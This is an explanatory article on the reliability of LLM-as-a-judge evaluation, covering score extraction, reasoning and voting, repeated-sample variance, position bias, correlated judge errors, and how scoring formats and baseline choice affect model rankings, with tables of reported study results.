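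The program first has to find the score token, which can be difficult in a long output. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle both images and text, notes that a program could mistake the numbers in "Step 2" or "5 charts" for the score. Its program looks for the first digit from 1 to 5 after "Score:". If that marker is missing, it looks for the words "score" or "rating" instead. The researchers checked 100 outputs from each of three judges by hand and found no extraction errors.

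Some providers reveal only part of the distribution. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so the researchers assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score outside the list. This has little effect on the mean score unless a missing score was fairly likely. Score probabilities are harder to read on longer scales, because a score such as 85 may take two tokens, and the probability of the first digit then covers every score that begins with 8.

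### What changes when the judge reasons first

Suppose 60% of a judge's explanations mention a factual error and lead to a 6, while the other 40% omit it and lead to an 8. The mean over many runs is 6.8. But once the judge has written an explanation, it puts nearly all the probability at the score token on one score, so the mean computed from those probabilities is close to either 6 or 8. To estimate the 6.8, the evaluator has to sample several explanations and average their scores.

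This is why Wang, Zhang and Choi found such a narrow distribution after written reasoning, especially for GPT-4o. They also found that this narrowing often made the judge less accurate. Because the distribution is so narrow, reading the probabilities after one explanation can add very little for GPT-4o, though it may still help with a smaller judge such as Llama-3.1-8B.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which compares models' answer probabilities with the variation in human labels, describes a similar process. Explanations typically end with a firm conclusion, which determines the answer but doesn't establish how plausible the alternatives are. For example, a judge could write that a response is good but flawed without estimating whether a 7 is twice as likely as an 8.

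Reasoning also makes majority voting more useful. Greedy decoding follows a single explanation, which can end in a verdict that most other explanations wouldn't reach. A majority vote over sampled explanations can correct this. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had judges check summaries for factual consistency, the majority of three runs was more accurate than a single run on average. For Qwen3-32B and the distilled DeepSeek model, which both reason at length, the majority was also more accurate than the best of the three runs.

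### How much five samples add

Yamauchi and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the majority, median and mean of five sampled scores. Their judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, scored BiGGen Bench responses from 1 to 5. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.635 for greedy decoding, 0.647 for the majority, 0.648 for the median and 0.666 for the mean.

They then removed the evaluation criteria, the reference answer or both. Each cell shows the correlation for greedy decoding, then the correlation for the mean of five scores.

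| Judge | Full prompt | No criteria | No reference answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.635 / 0.666 | 0.571 / 0.591 | 0.614 / 0.638 | 0.466 / 0.487 |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 0.636 / 0.664 | 0.507 / 0.570 | 0.612 / 0.641 | 0.378 / 0.422 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.593 / 0.641 | 0.524 / 0.555 | 0.551 / 0.581 | 0.273 / 0.346 |

The mean was the best of the four methods in all 12 cases. Yamauchi and colleagues say this is because the mean can be 4.5 when a judge's scores are split between 4 and 5, while the majority and the median must be whole numbers.

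A good prompt improved the correlation more than averaging did. For GPT-4o with reasoning, using the mean instead of the greedy score raised the correlation by 0.031, about as much as including a reference answer (0.028) but less than including the scoring criteria (0.075). Leaving out both the reference answer and the criteria lowered it by 0.179, more than the two separate losses combined, so each seems to partly make up for the other's absence. Criteria that described only the scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation of all, which suggests that describing 2, 3 and 4 added little.

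Majority voting also beat greedy decoding by between 0.007 and 0.038 when GPT-4o scored without reasoning, although in theory it should only approach the greedy score. This is probably because five votes are too few to find the most probable score every time. When a 4 and a 5 are almost equally likely, the majority is sometimes 4 and sometimes 5, so over many responses it keeps some of the information in the mean.

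With the full prompt, the mean of five direct scores (0.664) nearly matched the mean of five scores with reasoning (0.666), and direct scores cost much less. Reasoning helped more when the prompt omitted the criteria. Both judges are several generations old, so newer ones may not show gains of the same size.

### How many votes are enough

Yagubyan provides the most detailed data on repeated votes. Each of the 29 pairs had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each pair 50 times and scored every response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10, all at a temperature of 1.

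The scores were noisy, like the pairwise verdicts. The intraclass correlation of a single score was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variation in scores came from repeating the call. That share is high partly because nearly all the responses were good, with average scores above 9, so there was little real difference between them to detect.

A response's score typically varied by about 0.6 points (one standard deviation) between runs, while the average gaps between the two responses were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. The judge would have to score each response about 22 times for a gap of 0.36 to equal two standard errors, and about 80 times for a gap of 0.19.

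For the comparisons, Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 votes and checked how often the majority of each subset matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. On average, it took about 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

These averages combine two very different groups. On the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, one vote was enough for 90% and three for 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes for 90% and didn't reach 95% even with 50. The table explains the gap by showing how often a majority vote returns the judge's more likely verdict, assuming only two possible verdicts and independent calls.

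| Probability of the more likely verdict | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 86% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

Collecting eleven votes on every pair would be wasteful, because clear cases don't need that many and near ties remain uncertain anyway. Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 votes and collecting 20 to 50 only for borderline pairs. An evaluator could also record a borderline pair as a near tie, which is probably the more accurate description.

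Yagubyan didn't collect human labels for these pairs, so matching the 50-vote verdict doesn't show that a verdict is correct. When a judge is compared with human scores instead, more votes can stop helping sooner. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two transcripts meant the same thing. Taking the majority of three rounds raised the correlation with human scores from 0.8543 to 0.8628, but five or seven rounds did no better overall.

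If the goal is to estimate a model's average score, new questions usually help more than repeated scores. For N questions with k scores each, the variance of the average is:

`variance = V_questions / N + V_repeats / (N * k)`

Here V_questions is the variance between questions and V_repeats is the variance between repeated scores for the same response. Averaging repeated scores reduces only the contribution from V_repeats. If V_questions is 55.3% of the total variance and V_repeats is 44.7%, as Yagubyan reports, scoring 1,000 questions once gives a standard error 44% smaller than scoring 200 questions five times, with the same number of judge calls.

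### Did the judge flip, or did the order change?

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between the main runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips. A judge that always picked the first response would appear to flip about half the time, even though its choice would never change if the order stayed the same.

The response order probably also changed across the ten comparisons per pair at temperature zero, since Yagubyan describes them only as a repeat of the comparison, but the results aren't broken down by order. If it did change, position bias could explain most of the remaining flips. Over ten shuffled runs, a judge that always picked the first response would have an average flip rate of 38% and a maximum of 50%. GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on seven questions, where its flip rate averaged about 33% and reached a maximum of 50%. Rounding errors on near ties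 could produce similar figures, so a test with a fixed order would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

The direct evidence of position bias is also ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini favored "A" on 21 of the 29 questions, but the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have preferred its own response.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated these causes by combining 48 wordings of the judge's prompt with both presentation orders and making four calls for each combination, on 40 items. With Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut disagreement between two identical calls from about 35% to 0.6%, but raised their measure of how much the verdict depends on the wording from 0.011 to 0.054.

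For example, suppose one wording gives A a probability of 73% at T = 1 and another gives it 27%. At temperature zero, the first wording always produces A and the second always produces B. An evaluator who repeats only one of them will see perfect agreement and never learn that the verdict depends on the wording. Yagubyan found this dependence at T = 1, where a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

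### Votes that end in a tie

An evaluator can split the votes equally between the two orders, but then a low temperature can produce more ties. In the earlier example, the judge picks A with a probability of 82% when A comes first and 38% when it comes second. With two votes in each order at T = 1, A wins about 46% of the time, B wins 14%, and 40% end in a 2-2 tie. With greedy decoding, the result is always a 2-2 tie.

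The measured effect of greedy decoding on accuracy then depends heavily on how the evaluator treats these ties. If A is the correct answer, greedy decoding lowers accuracy from 46% to zero when a tie counts as no decision, but only from 66% to 50% when a coin toss settles ties. Feng, Meng and colleagues found that changing the tie rule alone shifted the estimated effect of a lower temperature on Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

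Voting isn't always better than a single call. One study used a set of trial calls to choose between the two methods in each of five settings. On 120 new items, the chosen method was an average of 5.89 points more accurate than the other.

If the judge can declare a tie, majority voting can hide how strong the evidence is. Suppose ten votes on one pair give five for A, four for B and one tie, while ten votes on another give four for A, none for B and six ties. Majority voting declares A the winner of the first pair and calls the second a tie, although the judge never preferred B in the second. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) captures this difference with two numbers. The first is the margin among votes that aren't ties, which is 1 out of 9 for the first pair and 4 out of 4 for the second. The second is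 the share of votes that aren't ties, which is 90% for the first pair and 40% for the second. The method fits a statistical model to both numbers before it decides on a winner or a tie.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ways of combining verdicts from differently worded prompts. On three datasets, averaging the verdicts gave correlations with human scores of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54, while taking the majority verdict gave 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44. Accepting a verdict only if more than half of the prompts agreed on it gave the highest correlations (0.63, 0.62 and 0.55), but this method apparently leaves out the items without such agreement, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers used the average for those items, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which is better than plain averaging on only the first dataset.

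### Errors that repetition keeps

As with checklist items, averaging removes only the errors that differ between calls. If the correlation between the errors of any two votes is r, then n votes are worth this many independent ones:

`effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) * r)`

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated this correlation on LLMBar for groups of votes from the same model. It was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges, so nine votes are worth barely more than one independent vote. For the MiniMax judges it was between 0.664 and 0.706, so nine votes would be worth about 1.4.

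Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges' errors was 0.391, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so even requiring a unanimous vote would not have caught those mistakes. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

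Collecting more votes in the same order would not correct position bias, because a judge can repeat this error almost perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning suppressed. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score in the study, 0.992 on MT-Bench, but also the strongest position bias. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won 50% of the comparisons, but one won about 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability score of 0.988, and one position won about 62% of its comparisons.

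Averaging repeated scores makes a judge's results more stable, but it doesn't correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Nine judges met the study's standard for stability with a single score, and the other three needed the average of two. But the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Lowering the temperature to zero moved the averages by at most 9 points.

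There was little to gain from repeating judgments. Differences between repeated scores made up only 7.8% of the total variation, compared with 16.7% for differences in the judges' overall strictness. With three scores averaged, Sonnet 4.6 had a root-mean-square error of 243 points. If its scores varied between runs as much as the average judge's, an unlimited number of repeats would lower this error to about 242. Removing its average offset of 189 points instead would lower it to about 153.

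The judges also scored essays from four English assignments, each of which had two trained human raters. Even with three scores averaged, the best judge was closer to one rater than the two raters were to each other on only one assignment. On another, its typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two raters.

Correcting each judge's average offset from human scores helped more. The researchers estimated this offset from 100 human-scored Brazilian essays, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. This reduced the typical error across the judges from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays to estimate the offset reduced it to 167.

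Even after the correction, the scores are not accurate enough for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction and 10% after it. But the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions after the correction differed from the human reference.

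## Which format orders models most reliably

A program ranks models by combining thousands of verdicts into one score per model and sorting the models by that score. The scoring format determines what kind of score can be computed and how many judge calls it requires.

### From verdicts to a ranking

With single-answer scoring, evaluators usually report a model's mean score over all prompts. They can also compare two models prompt by prompt and count how often each scores higher. The two methods can rank the models differently. Suppose A scores one point higher than B on 60 prompts, B scores eight points higher than A on 10, and the rest are ties. B has the higher mean because its leads total 80 points and A's total 60, but A wins on six times as many prompts.

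Pairwise comparison takes the fewest judgments when each model is compared only with one fixed model, called the baseline, and ranked by its win rate against it. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work this way. If A beats the baseline on 70% of prompts and B beats it on 60%, A ranks higher, although the judge never compares A with B.

The Bradley-Terry model can combine comparisons between any pairs of models. It gives each model i a strength s_i and assumes that:

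`P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))`

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger model a 73% chance. A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts and B beats C on 70%. With C's strength fixed at 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is 1.25. These strengths predict that A will beat C on 78% of prompts, even though the two were never compared.

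If the judge does compare A with C and A wins only 70% of the time, no three strengths fit all the results. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting strengths are about 0.99 for A, 0.71 for B and 0 for C. These imply that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 67% and A beats C 73%.

When every pair of models is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the same order as average win rates. It is more useful when models have faced different opponents, as on Chatbot Arena, where ranking by win rate could place a mediocre model high because its opponents were weak.

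### What each format costs

The table shows the number of judge calls for 500 prompts. The baseline is one of the 20 models, and each pairwise comparison takes two calls to cover both orders.

| Design | Calls for 20 models | Extra calls for a 21st model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scores | 10,000 | 500 |
| Comparison with one baseline | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparison of all pairs | 190,000 | 20,000 |

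A checklist takes the same number of calls as single-answer scoring if the judge answers all the items at once. With ten items per prompt and a separate call for each item, it takes 100,000 calls.

Two older benchmarks show similar differences in price. In *WildBench* (2024), scoring one model's responses cost $5 and took ten minutes, while comparing them with three baselines cost three to four times as much. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports a cost of $20 per evaluation.

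### Why noisy verdicts can still give the right order

Random errors pull every win rate toward 50% but don't change the order of the models. Suppose a perfect judge would prefer A to B on 60% of prompts, and the actual judge picks the wrong response 20% of the time, at random. A then wins 56% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Over 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points, so A is still 2.7 standard errors above 50%. The evaluator needs nearly three times as many prompts to be as certain of the order as with a perfect judge.

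A judge's bias toward one model doesn't average out over more prompts. If the judge gives B a fifth of the prompts that A should win, because B writes longer answers, A's win rate falls from 60% to 48% and stays there even after 50,000 prompts.

Both effects appear in the Chatbot Arena data from Han and Kim. They took 23 pairs of models where voters clearly preferred one model, drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons, and checked how often each sample favored that model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judges, 25 verdicts were enough to get at least 95% of the samples right on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, presumably because voters differ in taste. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not reach 95% at any sample size on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively.

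Repeating the evaluation with another company's judge catches only the errors that the two judges don't share. Haiku and Flash-Lite picked the same winner for all 23 pairs, including one wrong winner. Haiku and Luna agreed on a statistically significant winner for only eight pairs, and were right about seven. An evaluator without human votes would have had no conclusion for the other 15.

Some biases are common to many judges. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 ways of judging the responses of 63 models to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Most of these judges strongly favored Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank across the judges was 38th.

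A judge can also rank models incorrectly even when it treats them all alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that if a judge behaves the same way across models, this is enough to identify the correct ranking with two score levels, but not with three or more. For example, if a pass-fail judge passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, a model with 60% good responses gets a pass rate of 66%, and one with 50% gets 60%, so the better model stays ahead.

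Suppose a judge scores on three levels, where bad, fair and good responses deserve 0, 1 and 2 points, and it gives fair responses a 0 but scores the others correctly. Model A writes only fair responses, so it deserves an average of 1. Model B writes 40% good and 60% bad responses, so it deserves 0.8. The judge gives A an average of 0 and B an average of 0.8, which reverses their order.

This is an argument for yes/no questions, but not necessarily for a whole checklist. If the judge detects failures on one item much better than on another, the total score can still put two models in the wrong order.

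### Which errors cost the most

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that common measures of consistency give a misleading picture of how well a judge ranks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two texts differ in strength by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts also differ by Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the better text should win 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is only weak evidence against the correct ranking. With Δ = 3, the better text should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker text counts 30 times as heavily.

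Judges change their verdicts mostly on close pairs, where the model predicts that verdicts will vary. These changes tend to average out over many comparisons. An overall consistency rate weights every pair equally, so it mostly reflects the errors that affect the ranking least.

Brocai and Becker first tested the argument in a simulation. All the simulated judges agreed with a simulated human on 60% of comparisons, but some spread their disagreements evenly while others concentrated them on pairs that were far apart in strength. The more the disagreements fell on these distant pairs, the worse the ranking became. The result also held for other distributions of strength, though the differences shrank when judges agreed with the human more often or chose at random on close pairs.

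They then had six small judges compare pairs of real texts in both orders. One set, CLEAR, has 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. The other, ASAP 2.0, has 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. In the table, "consistency" is the share of pairs for which the judge picked the same text in both orders. "Far pairs" are the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in human ratings, and "ranking" is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

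| Judge | CLEAR, consistency on all / far pairs | CLEAR, ranking | ASAP, consistency on all / far pairs | ASAP, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% / 90% | 0.691 | 79% / 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% / 96% | 0.825 | 73% / 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% / 92% | 0.755 | 78% / 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% / 97% | 0.788 | 83% / 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% / 46% | 0.676 | 34% / 53% | 0.668 |
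| Gemma 3 12B | 76% / 96% | 0.830 | 84% / 95% | 0.735 |

On 78% of the CLEAR pairs, Gemma 3 4B chose the text shown first, even when the order was swapped. Yet it ranked the passages almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano, whose choice changed with the order on only 22% of pairs. Comparing each pair in both orders turned Gemma's contradictory verdicts into ties, and its remaining verdicts were enough for a rough ranking.

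Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs (not statistically significant), and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

With only 12 data points from six judges, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation, so the 0.56 doesn't show that overall consistency is useless. In Feng and colleagues' test, less consistent judges made more errors, though on single questions rather than in a ranking. Consistency on far pairs is hard to use in practice because an evaluator needs human ratings to know which pairs are far apart, and could use those ratings to check the judge's ranking directly.

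### When the leading models are nearly equal

Errors on close pairs matter little if the aim is to sort 200 essays from worst to best. But people who use a leaderboard often want to know which of the top few models is best, and those models may all be close. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more in such cases.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured judge noise on a German public administration benchmark of 39 models. GPT-4o Mini repeated its judgments of 200 samples per task ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The 95% intervals for its average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones. But all the models scored between 0.49 and 0.70 on question answering, so neighbors in the ranking were only about 0.006 apart on average, and judge noise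 alone could swap many of them.

The limited number of test questions adds uncertainty. In question answering, the top model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others, and only 2 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking had clearly different scores. Summarization gave a more precise ranking with a clear winner. Scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between runs of GPT-4o Mini, so using a different judge would change the scores more than rerunning the same one.

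A high correlation over a whole leaderboard can hide this problem. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, recomputed Kendall's tau for several benchmarks using only models with similar benchmark scores. Arena-Hard's tau with the human ranking was 0.773 over all pairs of models, but 0.207 over pairs less than two points apart, a gap about the size of the improvements that recent papers reported. A tau of 0.207 means the benchmark ordered about 60% of these pairs as voters did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

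The length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval fell from 0.869 to 0.196 at the same margin. MT-Bench, which uses single-answer scores, fell from 0.788 to 0.349 for models less than half a point apart. Each benchmark has its own scale, so these figures don't show which format orders close models more reliably.

People may be unable to separate some of these models either. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by leaving out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped on Chatbot Arena. Tau still fell sharply for almost every judge as the remaining pairs got closer in rating. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, it dropped by about 0.25 for models around 40 rating points apart.

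### Scores against direct comparisons

Gao and colleagues also provide the most direct test of the formats. They ranked the same 18 models with different judges and formats on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. The table shows Kendall's tau for four of their 12 judges. In the last two columns, the judge only names the better of two responses, and the baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.

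| Judge and prompts | Mean score | Scores turned into wins | All pairs | One baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | 0.869 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard | 0.856 | 0.778 | 0.843 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard | 0.477 | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.765 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Arena-Hard | 0.516 | 0.203 | 0.595 | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
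| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.778 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval | 0.399 | 0.726 | 0.765 | 0.712 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, AlpacaEval | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.386 | 0.333 |

For the two GPT-4 judges, the better format depends on the prompts. Mean scores did best on Arena-Hard, and comparisons did best on AlpacaEval. The differences are small. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, so the 0.065 lead that mean scores have on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge amounts to about five pairs.

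Llama 3.1 70B ordered models much more reliably with pairwise comparisons than with mean scores. On Arena-Hard, its comparisons reversed about 14 of the 153 pairs of models, while its mean scores reversed about 40. Gao and colleagues found that smaller judges gave most responses very similar scores, which made the averages nearly useless. Converting the scores into wins for the higher-scoring response to each prompt often recovered some of the lost information, because it kept small differences between responses, but it didn't help Mixtral on Arena-Hard.

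Comparing all pairs of 18 models takes 17 times as many calls as scoring each response once. When Gao and colleagues gave both formats the same number of calls, single-answer scoring was slightly better for strong judges, but pairwise comparison was still considerably better for weaker ones. They also found that spreading a fixed number of comparisons over many prompts ranked models better than concentrating them on a few.

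Rankings usually got worse when the judge had to say how much better one response was instead of just naming a winner. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell from 0.748 to 0.503 when the judge chose among five verdicts from "much worse" to "much better". The decline was largest for open models, which may have had trouble following the more complicated instructions.

This may help explain why Gera and colleagues reached a less favorable verdict on pairwise comparison. They had ten LLM judges evaluate the Arena-Hard responses in four ways and computed the average tau with the human ranking:

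| Format | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
| Label from "very bad" to "very good" | 0.74 |
| Comparison with one baseline | 0.71 |
| Probability of "yes" to "Is this a good response?" | 0.68 |

Both kinds of score did significantly better than the other two formats. But the comparisons used the five-level verdict and a single baseline, so the result isn't evidence against simple comparisons of all pairs. The gap is also modest. Fifty-nine of the models had a human ranking, giving 1,711 pairs, so a difference of 0.04 in tau corresponds to ordering about 34 more pairs as humans did.

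The best format depended on the judge. GPT-4o ranked models best when it compared responses with the baseline (tau 0.82), while Qwen2.5 72B reached the highest tau of all, 0.83, with verbal labels. The method of combining the verdicts, such as mean scores, win rates or the Bradley-Terry model, made no significant difference on average.

The scoring setup can matter as much as the format. Llama 3.1 70B reached a tau of 0.80 with scores from 0 to 100, far higher than Gao and colleagues got from its scores on the same prompts. The two studies used different scoring instructions and ranked different models, so either difference could explain the gap.

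The yes/no probabilities may have done worst because they were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the order depended on tiny differences between them. Scores gave more ties, but among the untied responses they tended to exaggerate the advantage of strong models. For example, when one model won about 80% of human votes against another, it often won more than 90% of the comparisons based on Llama 3.1 405B's judgments. Judges that exaggerated in this way ranked models somewhat better, since two models are easier to order when the gap between them is wide.

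*WildBench* found a small advantage for pairwise comparison over single-answer scoring. GPT-4 Turbo judged responses to 1,024 prompts in both formats, with the same checklists in the prompt. For 14 models, the pairwise ranking had a tau of 0.912 with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, compared with 0.846 for the single-answer ranking and 0.890 for Arena-Hard. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so the pairwise format ordered four pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, single-answer scoring seven and Arena-Hard five.

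The pairwise result averages comparisons with three baselines, so it used about three times as many judgments. But comparisons with any one baseline also did better than the scores, with a Spearman correlation between 0.965 and 0.982, compared with 0.943 for the scores.

Removing the checklist slightly lowered the ordinary correlation between the single-answer scores and the human ratings, from 0.925 to 0.905. But none of these three experiments ranked models by a score computed from checklist answers, so the evidence that such a score can match pairwise comparison is only indirect.

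A strong judge can therefore rank models about as well from single scores as from comparisons, with fewer calls. For a weak judge, comparisons are usually worth the extra calls, although a confident tone biases them more easily. The strong judges in these experiments are now several generations old, so testing both formats against some human votes is safer than relying on either result.

The trial should measure how well the judges rank models. Gao and colleagues ordered 12 judges by how often they agreed with people on individual comparisons, and again by how well they ranked models. The two orders differed considerably, even with the same prompts and responses.

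### How the baseline can change the order

When models are ranked by win rate against a single baseline, their order can also depend on which baseline is used. In *WildBench*, Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4 Turbo (−19.0 versus −20.4, on a scale from −100 to 100) and against Llama 2 70B (50.2 versus 46.3). Opus scored higher against Claude 3 Haiku (34.3 versus 31.9), and it also ranked higher on Chatbot Arena.

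In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 173,250 comparisons per judge. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked how well the comparisons against it reproduced the full ranking.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 0.818. The Gemma-based ranking reversed about 5 of the 231 pairs of models, and the o3-based ranking reversed about 21. Very weak baselines also did badly.

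An extreme baseline makes many prompts uninformative, because a prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different results against the baseline. When o3 was the baseline, every other model lost to it on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On average, two models got different results on 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative choice.

This also determines how many prompts an evaluator needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if the better of two models wins on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Getting that many takes about 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. Taking the strength of each preference into account would reduce the number for an average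 baseline from 1,143 to 930.

A baseline that reproduces the judge's own full ranking doesn't necessarily give the order closest to the human one. Qwen3 32B was only average at reproducing the full ranking, but its tau with Chatbot Arena was 0.581, compared with 0.514 for Gemma 3 27B. o3 was the worst baseline by both measures, with a tau of 0.324 with Chatbot Arena.

Human votes show the same problem. Xu, Gaur and colleagues used 55,000 of them to rank models by win rate against a single baseline model. They tried ten baselines, and every resulting ranking correlated below 0.6 with Chatbot Arena's official one. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each ranking used only the votes involving its baseline. They also found that a baseline generally works best for models close to it in ability, so a benchmark may need a new baseline as models improve.

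Single-answer scoring needs no baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when choosing between two or three. With three models and 500 prompts, judging each pair in both orders takes only 3,000 calls, and every prompt with a winner provides evidence about the pair being compared.
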